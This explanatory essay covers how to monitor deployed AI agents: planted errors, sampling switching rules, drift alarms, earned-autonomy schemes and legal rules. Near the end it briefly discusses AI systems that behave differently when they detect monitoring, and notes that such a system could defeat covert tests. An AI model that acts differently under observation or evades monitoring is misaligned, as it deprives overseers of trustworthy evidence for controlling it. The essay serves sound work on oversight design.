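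Anthropic studied its own product, and it benefits commercially when customers let the agent do more. Its model, Claude, made many of the classifications, including which tasks counted as successful. The company acknowledges these limits and claims only that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight. It also argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The study doesn't report how many errors users missed, so it can't show whether that argument is right.

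To decide between the two explanations, engineers would have to examine a random sample of finished work without knowing who had supervised it. They could then compare the share of the agent's errors that each user caught in early and late sessions, on equally difficult tasks. This share should fall with experience if complacency is the main cause, but hold steady or rise, at least for serious errors, if supervision has become better targeted. Requiring step-by-step approval in randomly chosen sessions would also show whether it prevents errors that later tests and interruptions miss.

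### Planted errors

Most companies have only a record of corrections, which can make an agent look better than it is. The correction rate is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers catch. In the payment example, corrections fell thirtyfold, from 90 per 10,000 tasks to 3, but errors fell only tenfold. Three corrections could also mean that the agent made three or four errors and the reviewer caught nearly all of them.

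Weber and Taneja (2026) acknowledge in *The Digital Apprentice* that this problem affects their own proposal, which gives an agent more freedom partly on the basis of a low correction rate (the next section covers such schemes). They recommend periodic seeded checks, in which someone inserts errors to see whether the reviewer notices. Both work for a company, Pheo. Their small trial measured the quality of an AI system's output, so it provides no evidence on whether seeded checks keep reviewers alert.

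A company can estimate how many errors a reviewer misses by planting some of its own. Suppose it mixes 20 faulty payments into the reviewer's normal work. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors will find about 18 of them, and one who catches 30% will find about 6, so the two are usually easy to tell apart. If the reviewer catches 30% and has also corrected 3 real errors, dividing 3 by 0.3 gives an estimate of 10 real errors, 7 of them undetected. This estimate is rough because it depends on only 3 corrections. Without planted errors, though, an auditor would have to recheck about 10,000 tasks perfectly to find those 7.

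Many countries already require airports to use Threat Image Projection, a system that adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-ray images of passengers' bags (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 2026). Screeners who spot one learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard need further training.

Planted targets can also make people search better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for the letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. For some students, they mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T, and revealed the answer after each of these. These students found more of the real targets, without a significant increase in false alarms. Further tests suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from feedback alone.

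Measuring attention therefore takes far fewer planted errors than restoring it. The extra displays raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. In the payment example, raising the share of faulty tasks from 0.1% to just 10% would take about 1,100 planted errors for every 10,000 real tasks. Other methods have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried in later work. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also caused more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen.

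Planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had students look for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted displays. A reviewer who catches every planted error in a payment amount may still approve a payment to the wrong supplier. The best errors to plant are probably ones the agent has made before and reviewers initially missed, though a company can't plant a kind of error that nobody has discovered. The company also has to make sure that a planted payment isn't sent if a reviewer approves it. This is easier for airports, because their planted guns are only images on a screen.

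## Rules that set the amount of monitoring by the record

A company that knows how many errors its reviewers miss must still decide how much of a system's work they should check, and when the system's record justifies changing that amount. Managers who decide case by case may check too little after a few weeks without problems, or overreact to a single failure. A rule fixed in advance makes both mistakes less likely. Factories have used such rules since the Second World War, and some laws on AI and automated systems contain cruder versions.

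### Sampling that follows the record

During the war, the US military needed a way to accept munitions without inspecting every item, as the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains. Inspectors took a random sample from each batch and accepted the batch if the sample contained no more than a set number of defective items. The standard that grew out of this, MIL-STD-105, also made the strictness of inspection depend on how earlier batches had done. The Army stopped supporting it in 1995, but the international standard ISO 2859-1 continues the method. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* sets out its rules, which amount to a short algorithm:

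1. Start with normal inspection.
2. Switch from normal to tightened inspection after rejecting two batches out of five or fewer in a row.
3. Switch from tightened back to normal after accepting five batches in a row.
4. Stop inspecting, and stop accepting batches, after rejecting five while on tightened inspection.
5. Switch from normal to reduced inspection when the "switching score" reaches 30.
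6. Switch from reduced back to normal after rejecting one batch.

A supplier earns reduced inspection by building up a switching score, which starts at zero. If the plan allows at most one defective item in a sample, each accepted batch adds 2 points, so the supplier needs 15 accepted batches in a row. If the plan allows two or more, a batch adds 3 points only if it would also have passed the next stricter quality limit, so the supplier needs ten such batches in a row. Any other result resets the score to zero. A supplier already on reduced inspection loses it after one bad batch.

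Suppose a company applies these rules to an agent that prepares payments in batches of 2,000, and wants no more than 1.5% of the payments to be wrong. For batches of this size, the textbook's normal plan checks 125 payments and allows five errors. The tightened plan also checks 125 but allows only three errors. The reduced plan checks 50 and allows three, so a good record reduces the checking by 60%.

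Reduced inspection makes it harder to notice when the agent gets worse. If the agent's error rate jumps to 5%, a batch has a 12% chance of passing tightened inspection, 40% of passing normal inspection and 76% of passing reduced inspection. On average, about three bad batches, with some 300 wrong payments, would pass reduced inspection before reviewers rejected one. Fewer than one would pass normal inspection.

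Even so, a rule that uses the record can do better than any single fixed plan. The textbook describes a very simple scheme that Romboski proposed in 1969. Inspectors always check 20 items. They allow one defective item if they accepted the previous batch and none if they rejected it. If P_N is the chance that a batch passes the lenient plan and P_T the chance that it passes the strict one, the long-run share of accepted batches is

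P_T / [(1 − P_N) + P_T]

| Plan (20 items per batch) | Accepts batches with 2% defective | Accepts batches with 8% defective |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow one defective item | 94% | 52% |
| Always allow none | 67% | 19% |
| Switch between the two | 92% | 28% |

Switching between the lenient and strict plans stops most of the bad supplier's batches without extra checking, and the good supplier fares almost as well as under the lenient plan alone. This works because the bad supplier spends 72% of the time under the strict plan and the good one only 8%. It depends on each supplier's quality staying fairly steady, so that the last batch helps predict the next.

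*MIL-STD-1916*, a later American military standard, requires more than a good record for reduced inspection. Ten batches in a row must be accepted, production must be steady, and the government must be satisfied with the supplier's quality system and consider less inspection desirable. Normal inspection resumes if production becomes irregular, even if nobody has found a defect. A supplier on tightened inspection must also correct the cause of the defects before returning to normal. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent of irregular production is a new model, a new prompt or a different mix of tasks. Any of these should restart the count, much as proven-in-use standards require.

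Cook (2022) points out in *Military Standard 105* that manufacturers need objective procedures that don't require a statistician. The switching rules meet that need because a clerk can apply them. They also give suppliers a reason to improve. ISO (2013) says the switching rules in a related standard automatically protect the consumer when quality falls and give the supplier an incentive when it is good. For AI, the incentive would work only if the vendor paid for some of the checking.

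### Watching a model's error rate continuously

The owner of a deployed model wants to know about a problem as soon as possible, which means checking its outputs repeatedly as they arrive. An ordinary statistical test suits this poorly because its false alarm rate applies to a single look at the data, and each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a test meant to have a false alarm rate of 10%. When they repeated the test as data arrived, the rate quickly rose above 10%.

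Their own method raises an alarm as soon as

L_t > U + ε

U is an upper confidence bound on the model's error rate before deployment, which engineers calculate from labelled test data. ε is the increase they will tolerate. L_t is a lower confidence bound on the error rate in use, which they update after each checked output. The method calculates L_t so that it is valid at all times simultaneously. If the true error rate has not risen by more than ε, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, a level the engineers choose, such as 5%. This holds however long they monitor and however often they check the bound.

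The guarantee holds however the data change, even if they keep drifting. It requires independent outputs, a measure of error with a fixed maximum, and the right answers for at least some outputs, though these answers may arrive late.

The method also ignores changes that do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on altered ones. Only moving the digits within the image consistently set off the alarm, although people would probably consider that the least harmful change. In a second test, with fog added to photographs, only the thickest fog did consistent harm. An alarm for any change in the data would have called engineers out unnecessarily. But this evidence comes from simulations and artificially altered images, so it doesn't show how well the method works on a system in service.

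The amount of checking largely determines how fast any such method can react. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs a day and its error rate jumps from 1% to 5%, so that it makes 50 errors a day instead of 10. A reviewer who checks a random 1% of outputs and recognises every error finds the first one after two days on average, when about 100 wrong outputs have already gone out. Raising the share checked to 10% would catch about five errors a day.

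Finding an error does not prove that the error rate has risen, because the reviewer who checks 1% of outputs already used to find one every ten days. Suppose U + ε is 3%. Even a single test planned in advance would need about 460 checked outputs to have a 50% chance of showing that a 5% rate is above 3%, at a false alarm risk of 2.5%. A test that allows the results to be checked continuously needs more. At 1% review, collecting 460 takes 46 days, during which the system makes 2,300 errors. At 10% review, it takes about five days and the system makes 230 errors.

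A long good record can delay the alarm much further. When conditions change over time, the method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. If a system's error rate rises to 5% after 300 days at 1%, the average takes another 300 days to reach 3%. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every checked output and sounding the alarm when any test does. This will eventually produce false alarms, but on average the first will come no sooner than 1/δ checked outputs. With δ at 5%, that could mean one false alarm every 20 outputs, so engineers would have to choose a far smaller δ, such as 1 in 10,000.

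Later work has extended the method. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) directly addresses how to detect harmful changes and finds that the expected delay in detection is shorter when the change raises the error more. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) covers cases where nobody supplies the right answers, so its alarm uses only the data that reach the model. Such an alarm can't react if the right answer changes while the inputs look the same, as happened when "sick" became praise.

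### Severity and reversibility

These methods mostly count errors without regard to what they cost. Consider two agents with identical records of 10,000 tasks without a failure, each now handling 1,000 tasks a day. One drafts replies to customers, and an error costs $50 to fix. The other transfers money, and an error permanently loses $100,000. By the 3/n bound, either could still fail up to 0.3 times a day, a possible daily loss of $15 for the first agent and $30,000 for the second. If checking a task costs $1, checking everything costs $1,000 a day, which is a waste for the drafts but well worth it for the transfers.

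Whether an error can be undone also affects when the check has to happen. If reviewers sample 10% of drafts and find a new kind of mistake, staff can still correct the other 90%. If they find it in a sample of completed transfers, staff can stop the next bad transfer but can't recover the earlier ones. Reviewers therefore have to check irreversible actions beforehand, and checking a sample protects only the sampled actions until someone responds to what the reviewers find.

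A company can account for severity in a switching scheme by keeping separate records for more and less serious failures. *MIL-STD-1916* applies its rules separately to each characteristic, or group of characteristics, that inspectors check. An agent could likewise earn lighter review of its spelling while every change to a bank account number still needs approval. But the lowest defect limit in the textbook's version of the MIL-STD-105 tables is 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, so these tables contain no plan for a failure that must be much rarer than that.

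### Autonomy that an agent earns

Graduated autonomy applies similar rules to what an agent may do as well as to how many of its outputs people check. In the scheme Weber and Taneja proposed in June 2026, an agent moves through four stages separately for each skill. It first only observes, then produces drafts that people review in full, then produces outputs that a person must approve before they take effect, and finally acts alone while people handle exceptions.

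Let ρ(W) be the share of outputs that people corrected in a window W of consecutive outputs. After the observation stage, which ends when a person authorises it, promotion requires all of the following:

- ρ in the latest window is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- ρ in the latest window is at or below a fixed limit.
- Enough outputs reach a minimum quality score, if a validated way of scoring them exists.
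- A person explicitly approves the promotion, and the system records this.

The system demotes a skill automatically, without approval, if the correction rate rises above a second limit or the agent's inputs become too unfamiliar. The agent then has to qualify again. As with the sampling rules, an agent loses trust faster than it earns it.

Under the promotion conditions, an agent with no corrections can't be promoted, because its number of corrections can't fall below zero. An agent of constant quality meets the first condition nearly half the time by luck. The second is also easy to pass by luck if the windows are short. Suppose a window has 50 outputs and the limit is 2%, or one correction. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time passes this condition in 28% of windows, and has an 81% chance of passing it at least once in five windows. This is again the problem of repeated looks, but here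 a false result means more freedom for the agent rather than a false alarm.

Demotion is less reliable in the final stage, when people look only at exceptions. They make fewer corrections then, however well or badly the agent performs, so poor performance may not trigger a demotion. A company would have to keep checking a random sample of the autonomous work and testing whether its reviewers are still paying attention.

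Weber and Taneja tested the part of their system that measures and improves quality, using 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and a language model as judge. When they moved to a new topic, the average score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear next step was 0.770. This supports their decision to track several qualities separately, since the average alone could have hidden the low score. They report no promotions or demotions, so the trial doesn't show whether the rules trigger them at the right times.

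*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The paper defines five levels by the user's role, from operator, who directs the work, to observer, who can only watch and use an emergency off-switch. The developer submits the agent with a documented argument that it stays within a certain level, and the outside body runs its own tests. The certificate applies to one set of components (model, prompts and tools) in one environment. If either changes, the developer has to renew it, though a minor change may need only a quick review.

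A certificate like this never expires through age alone. That works well when an agent's environment changes in visible steps, such as a move to new software. It works poorly when the environment drifts slowly, because there may be no particular day on which it changed. The certificate also attests that the agent asks for help or approval when it should, but an agent can do that reliably and still make many mistakes in its work.

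Other proposals put more weight on evidence that the work is right. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) define five levels for programming agents, with requirements for each level and automatic demotion when the evidence worsens. To show the need for this, they examined 45 working sessions with an agent. They estimate that 23.4% of code-editing episodes ended without an independent check after the last edit (95% interval 17.1 to 35.7%). Only 42% of the items that the agent marked as complete after editing had evidence of a check between the edit and the marking. They propose that at least 95% should have such evidence before an agent may run several sessions that build on each other. The sessions all came from one developer, and their program detects whether a check ran but not whether the code passed it.

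Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, deals with permissions that become outdated while an action is waiting. Suppose a trading agent has permission to place large orders because it did well in tests under calm market conditions. It queues an order, and the market then becomes turbulent. The agent hasn't changed, but the tests no longer support its permission. Shajari's system lowers the agent's limit and gives the new set of permissions a new version number. A gateway rejects the queued order because it carries the old number. The same mechanism can restore the permission when suitable evidence is available again.

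The evidence for these ideas is uneven. Industry has used acceptance sampling for decades. Podkopaev and Ramdas proved their guarantee mathematically and tested the method offline. Shajari tested his system only with a simulated broker. The promotion rules of Weber and Taneja, the certificates of Feng and colleagues, and the levels of Khan and Kumar K S are proposals. None of these last four works reports a trial in which an agent gained and lost freedom in real work and caused fewer failures as a result.

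### Legal and supervisory rules

Legislators and supervisors face the same choice as companies, but only some of their rules refer to a system's record.

American law on medical devices mostly bases a manufacturer's duties on changes to the device and on harm. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to the FDA. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, explain how they will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company could plan to retrain a scan-reading program for a new scanner and commit to releasing the new version only if it misses no more bleeds than the old one on a fixed set of tests. This allows manufacturers to repair ageing models within the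 limits of the plan.

After clearance, a manufacturer generally has 30 days to report deaths and serious injuries to which its device may have contributed. It must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they recurred. The FDA can order additional surveillance of certain devices, including those whose failure could seriously harm health. These duties stay the same even after a device has performed well for ten years. They don't require the manufacturer to measure its model's accuracy each year, so a slow decline in accuracy can go unreported if nobody connects it with an injury.

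Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, under a documented plan. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and the article has no rule that reduces it after a number of good years. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

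Under Article 111, high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements begin to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest. A hiring program first sold in November 2027 could therefore avoid the monitoring duty for years, while a nearly identical one first sold in January 2028 would have it from the first day. The exemption does not depend on how much the older program has been used or whether it has worked well.

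There is a reasonable case for such an exemption, since companies could not have designed older products to meet later requirements. But it gives the owners of those products a reason to avoid major changes, including some that would repair an outdated model. The Act reduces this problem for the systems it does cover, much as the FDA's plans do. Changes that a provider specified and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications that require a new assessment.

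In California, a company needs one permit to test self-driving cars with a safety driver, another to test them without one, and a third to deploy them to the public. Draft rules that the state's DMV published in April 2025 would require at least 50,000 miles of driving in each testing stage for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. This is a legal form of graduated autonomy, based on miles driven instead of the system's age.

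The 50,000-mile requirement is better understood as time to discover common faults while the stakes are low than as proof that a car is safe. At the human rate of about four police-reportable crashes per million miles, a car would have an 82% chance of covering that distance without one. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a 37% chance. A severe enough problem can also lead a regulator to restrict cars however many miles they have driven, as in the DMV's freeway ban on Waymo.

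Bank supervision has the rule closest to acceptance sampling. Many large banks use models to estimate a daily trading loss that they should exceed on only 1 day in 100. Each day with a larger loss counts as an exception. Under a rule that the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, introduced in 1996, supervisors count the exceptions over the last 250 trading days. A model with up to four exceptions is in the green zone. A model with five to nine is in the yellow zone, and the bank normally has to hold more capital. A model with ten or more is in the red zone, and supervisors presume that it is faulty. In the original version, the multiplier that determines the capital requirement rose in steps from 3 to 4 as the number of exceptions increased.

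An accurate model has about an 11% chance of five or more exceptions in a year, but only a 0.03% chance of ten or more. This justifies treating the yellow zone as a warning and the red zone as near proof that the model is inaccurate. The rule is less reliable at catching inaccurate models, because a model whose losses exceed the figure twice as often as they should still has a 44% chance of ending the year in the green zone. Since the rule counts only one year of exceptions, five excellent years can't offset a bad one and delay the alarm, as they could with a lifetime average.

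| Rule | What sets the duty | Effect of a good record |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change plans | Change | No automatic effect, though data from use can support a plan |
| FDA injury reports and surveillance orders | Severity | None on the duty to report |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Severity and type of technology | No set reduction |
| AI Act, Article 111 | Date of market entry, then change | None |
| California permits | Exposure, with severity as an override | Helps a company qualify for the next stage |
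| Basel exception count | Number of recent exceptions | Keeps the capital requirement at its lowest level |

The Basel rule can rely so heavily on the record because exceptions are common by design and easy to recognise. Even a perfect model produces two or three a year, and the bank knows its profit or loss by the next day. Few AI systems have errors that are as frequent, clear and quick to appear.

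### What monitoring cannot yet measure

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports experts' views that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology collected at three workshops in 2025, along with its review of 87 papers. The paper does not measure how well monitoring performs, but several of the gaps it lists affect the figures that a rule based on the record would use.

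The most basic gap is that the right answers for deployed systems are often late, expensive or unavailable, so nobody can calculate an error rate. A bank soon learns whether its loss estimate was too low, but a company may never learn whether its chat model gave a customer good advice. Workshop participants also asked how to choose the starting level of performance and how far a system should fall below it before somebody acts. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, the starting level is U and the allowed drop is ε, which can't be derived mathematically.

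Rao and colleagues note that it is hard to record a harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any single case. A lending model that gives one group slightly worse terms could pass a review of every individual decision. Developers of models that anyone can download may see almost nothing of how people use them, so they can't count the demands or the failures.

A longer clean record doesn't justify fewer checks on a system that behaves differently when it detects monitoring, because the checks may have produced the good behaviour. Rao and colleagues list deceptive behaviour as the main barrier specific to security monitoring. A company could look for it by secretly varying the amount of checking and comparing the results, but the test would fail if the system noticed the variation.

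The experts also did not agree on how often to monitor. Participants asked whether monitoring should follow a set schedule, respond to particular events, or both, and one asked whether "continuous" means literally continuous. Participants also named the cost of thorough monitoring as a barrier, especially for agents with long tasks and wherever a person has to take part. The paper also cites a warning that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of AI systems they monitor live.

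### Rare catastrophes and limited reviewer time

Critics of record-based monitoring can object that a good record should never reduce the checks for rare catastrophic failures, and the arithmetic supports this objection. An agent that causes a disaster once in a million tasks has a 99% chance of completing 10,000 without one, so a clean record of that length is almost no evidence against the danger. If a disaster costs $100 million, the expected loss is $100 per task, and a $1 check that catches a tenth of such failures prevents an average of $10 in losses per task.

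The usual reply is that reviewers have limited time, and that spending it evenly leaves too little for the dangerous tasks. Suppose a company has 1,000 minutes a day to review 1,000 tasks, 50 of which could do serious and irreversible harm. If it divides the time evenly, each dangerous task gets one minute. If a good record allows the company to check only one in twenty of the other 950 tasks, at one minute each, those checks take about 48 minutes and leave about 19 minutes for each dangerous task. Reviewers may also stay more alert when they see fewer routine successes.

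This reply justifies moving reviewers' time towards dangerous tasks, but not checking those tasks less. The two positions are compatible if the record determines the amount of checking only for errors that are common enough to count and easy enough to correct, while severity sets a minimum for the rest. The company then has to decide in advance which tasks are dangerous. Sorting them by what the agent is able to do, such as sending money or deleting files, is safer than sorting them by how difficult they look, because an easy-looking task can still go badly wrong. The company still needs to check a random sample of the routine tasks to find any dangerous ones it misclassified.

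A minimum of human review doesn't help when almost every action could be catastrophic and there is no time to check it. For example, nobody can approve each movement of a driverless car at 60 miles per hour. For such systems, the minimum has to be automatic safeguards, such as an independent emergency brake, and limits on where they may operate. Engineers can test a simple brake on far more simulated hazards than the car would meet in years of driving, so they don't have to infer the brake's reliability from the car's good record.
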